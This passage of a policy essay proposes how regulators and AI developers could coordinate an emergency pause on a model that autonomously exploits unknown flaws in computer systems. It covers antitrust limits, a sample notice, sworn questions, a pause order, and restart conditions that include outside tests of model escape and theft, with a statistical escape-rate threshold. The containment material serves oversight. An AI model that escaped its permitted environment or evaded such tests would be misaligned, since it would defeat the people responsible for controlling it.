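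Mengesha thinks AI regulators can't learn from experience as slowly as nuclear regulators did, because AI failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. Developers say in their current safety policies when they will act, but other companies and governments can't see how they would decide what to do or what they expect of others. In a crisis, they might all be discussing this for the first time. Mengesha calls this a "coordination gap" and compares it with experiments on climate cooperation. In those experiments, players who didn't know the threshold for catastrophe stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even if they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

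The proposed remedy is a "note-exchange", in which companies and governments show one another their plans in advance. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry of possible emergencies. For each emergency, developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and could keep the most sensitive parts confidential.

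This seems a good use of quiet periods, and it would save time on deciding what to ask for, the step that delayed the NRC. Mengesha admits that companies have reasons to resist, since vague plans leave them freer to bargain. A registry also can't make a company follow its plan. Mengesha argues that openness alone may improve coordination a good deal. That is plausible for sharing warnings but less so for a pause, where each company gains by breaking its word.

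### Antitrust law and the fear of a cartel

Developers could try to solve that problem by agreeing to pause together, but American antitrust law may not let them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that the statutory protection for joint research only partly covers such a pact.

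Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one.

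Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) nevertheless reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

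These positions are closer than they sound. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Hardly anyone objects to rivals warning one another about a dangerous flaw, but people disagree about whether rivals may jointly decide how fast to develop AI.

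Four subscribers have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they claim in a proposed class action that the agreement reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, an Arabic report, says they filed it in the federal court for Northern California. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow down for safety, but object to leaving that to a private agreement. Their evidence seems thin, because it includes little more than executives publicly endorsing Amodei's essay and a July statement by senior staff asking for government support. A signed agreement to pause would give such a suit much stronger evidence.

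Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat such an agreement. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, so he would have stressed common safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition and is lawful because the restraint is needed for a legitimate joint purpose.

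Carmakers in Europe worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion for it. To avoid a similar agreement, an AI body should set minimum safeguards that any member is free to exceed.

Other critics think the safety argument is mainly a cover. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American AI giants would love to stop competing with one another and get protection from China, and have found a story that might let them. Matt Stoller, in an essay nuclear-news reposted as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), accepts that AI may be dangerous, perhaps even to human survival, but thinks ordinary negligence and fraud law can control the people who build it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also objects to rules written "behind an antitrust waiver".

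The danger may be real whatever the companies' motives are, and a lawsuit for negligence usually comes after the harm. But the critics are right that the companies shouldn't be the ones to decide. aicentral points out that a company which helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. INPO can call its recommendations mandatory because the utilities agreed to that, but an AI body run by the biggest developers would invite suspicion and an antitrust lawsuit if it told everyone to pause. An order from a public agency would largely avoid this problem, because each developer would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

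### A notice, sworn questions and an order to pause

In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the critical threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. Suppose another company, Developer A, makes a similar finding about a model that it uses only internally, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. Suppose also that an American agency has powers over AI like those the NRC has over reactors. If the deadlines matched those in real reactor cases, the response could run as follows.

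| Day | Step | Reactor precedent | Legal power needed | Possible in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer A calls the agency within eight hours | Discovery that a safety system could not have done its job | A reporting rule that covers threshold crossings as well as accidents | Only if A volunteers |
| 5 | The agency sends every developer a notice | Notice on the Davis-Besse cavity, 2002 | Permission to pass on what A reported | Yes, if A agrees, and A can also publish it alone |
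| 11 | The agency sends sworn questions | Bulletin on the cavity, 2002 | A power like Section 50.54(f) | In part, through the European Commission or the FTC |
| 14 | Developers give first answers | 72 hours to reply with a schedule, 1975 | The same | In part, though on slower timetables |
| 19 | The agency orders certain developers to pause | Orders five days after the NRC learned of the calculation error, 1979 | A power to halt training and internal use at once | No |
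| 21 | They stop | 48 hours to shut down, 1979 | The same | Only voluntarily |
| 31 | Developers give full answers | 20 days to finish inspections, 1975 | A power like Section 50.54(f) | In part |
| 39 | Deadline to contest the order | 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing, 1979 | A right to a hearing | No order to contest |

Developer A should isolate its own model on day 0 without waiting for anyone. The notice to the others could be short:

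> A developer has found that one of its models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The ability appeared during training on programming tasks. Tests six weeks earlier missed it because they stopped after two hours, and the model needed about twelve. The developer has moved the model to an isolated environment. Please consider whether your own models, including any still in training, could have this ability, and whether your tests run long enough to find it. You do not have to reply.

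The notice must at least disclose the ability, when in training it appeared, why earlier tests missed it, and what the developer has done in response. It can leave out the flaws the model found, the instructions testers used, and the details of training. It can also leave out Developer A's name, though with so few developers the others would probably guess it.

The questions go further because the agency needs to know which companies have the same problem:

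> An officer of the company must answer questions 1 to 3 within 72 hours and the rest within 20 days, all under oath.
>
> 1. Which of your models, whether in training, in internal use or on sale, score above the mark set for the programming test (both enclosed)?
> 2. Have you run the enclosed twelve-hour hacking test on each of them? What were the results, or when will you have them?
> 3. Who can use each model now, and can it reach the internet?
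> 4. How do you stop each model from being stolen or leaving its permitted systems? When did outsiders last test these protections, and what happened?
> 5. Are you using any of these models to build another?
> 6. If we ordered a pause, what would you need to keep running, and why?

The agency must explain why it is asking, state the threshold it is using, and share the tests in confidence. The programming test is a quick screen, since three days may not be enough to run the full hacking test on every model. The developers' answers can stay confidential, but the agency should publish how many companies replied and how many models scored above the threshold.

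The European Commission could already ask developers covered by the AI Act much of this. In the United States, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC require companies to answer written questions under oath. But the FTC is a consumer protection and competition agency, and it cannot suspend a model based on their answers.

By day 19 the agency would know which developers have a model above the screening mark. It should order a developer to stop only if its model has the ability without adequate protection, or if the developer can't yet show otherwise. As in 1979, the burden of proof would fall on the company. That is harsh on a company whose model turns out to be harmless, but the Davis-Besse case of 2001 shows the risk of waiting for proof that only a shutdown can provide.

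> Within 48 hours, stop training the models listed below and any model built from them, and stop all use of them outside an isolated environment. You may continue to test them, improve their protections, and use them under supervision to find flaws in systems whose owners have agreed to this. You may contest this order within 20 days but must comply in the meantime. The order ends for each model when that model meets the conditions below. The whole order expires after 90 days unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons.

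The public version must name the company, describe what has to stop and what may continue, cite the legal power, and state the conditions for restarting. The technical evidence can stay confidential. Congress would have to create that power, and the law would need to cover training and internal use, because a rule about sales would not cover Developer A's model. The law would also have to let the agency act on a reasonable suspicion, without first showing that the benefits exceed the costs.

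The exception for supervised defensive work matters in a cyber case. aicentral describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A total ban would stop work like this while attackers kept using whatever models they had. But the exception is also an obvious loophole, so the agency would need on-site inspectors to check how companies use it.

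### Ending the pause

In 1979 an owner could restart its reactor once it had dealt with the faulty pipes. The dangerous ability in an AI model will usually still be there at the end of a pause, because the developer wants to keep it. The condition therefore has to concern the protections around the model. A reasonable version would have four parts:

- The developer runs the twelve-hour test on the model and reports everything it can do.
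- An outside laboratory repeats a sample of the tests and gets similar results, as Brookhaven did with the pipe calculations.
- Outside testers try to steal the model, to get it to leave its environment, and to make any version meant for customers carry out a forbidden attack, and they fail.
- The agency decides within ten working days of receiving the results.

The third part needs a number, or the two sides will argue about it indefinitely. Suppose the agency will accept no more than one escape in 1,000 runs. Then 3,000 runs without an escape would give roughly 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit, because if the rate were exactly at the limit, testers would have only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no escapes. A developer whose system escaped once could still pass, but would need many more runs. The result applies only to situations like those in the tests, so people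 outside the company should design the tests.

Each company could restart as soon as it passed, just as the NRC let Maine Yankee restart almost three months before FitzPatrick. This would reward developers that already have good protections and avoid making the whole industry wait for the slowest company. It would also give a company less reason to suspect that a rival is using the pause to catch up.

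An American order would not bind foreign developers. Chinese state media have already dismissed Amodei's plan, and Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*'s remark that a global framework without China "is not quite global". This objection is serious for a pause of a year or more, but weaker for a pause of a few weeks that covers only particular models, especially if the alternative is that someone steals one of them. Developers and the government could still rehearse the first 14 days now, with an invented finding and voluntary answers, to learn how long replies take before they need them.
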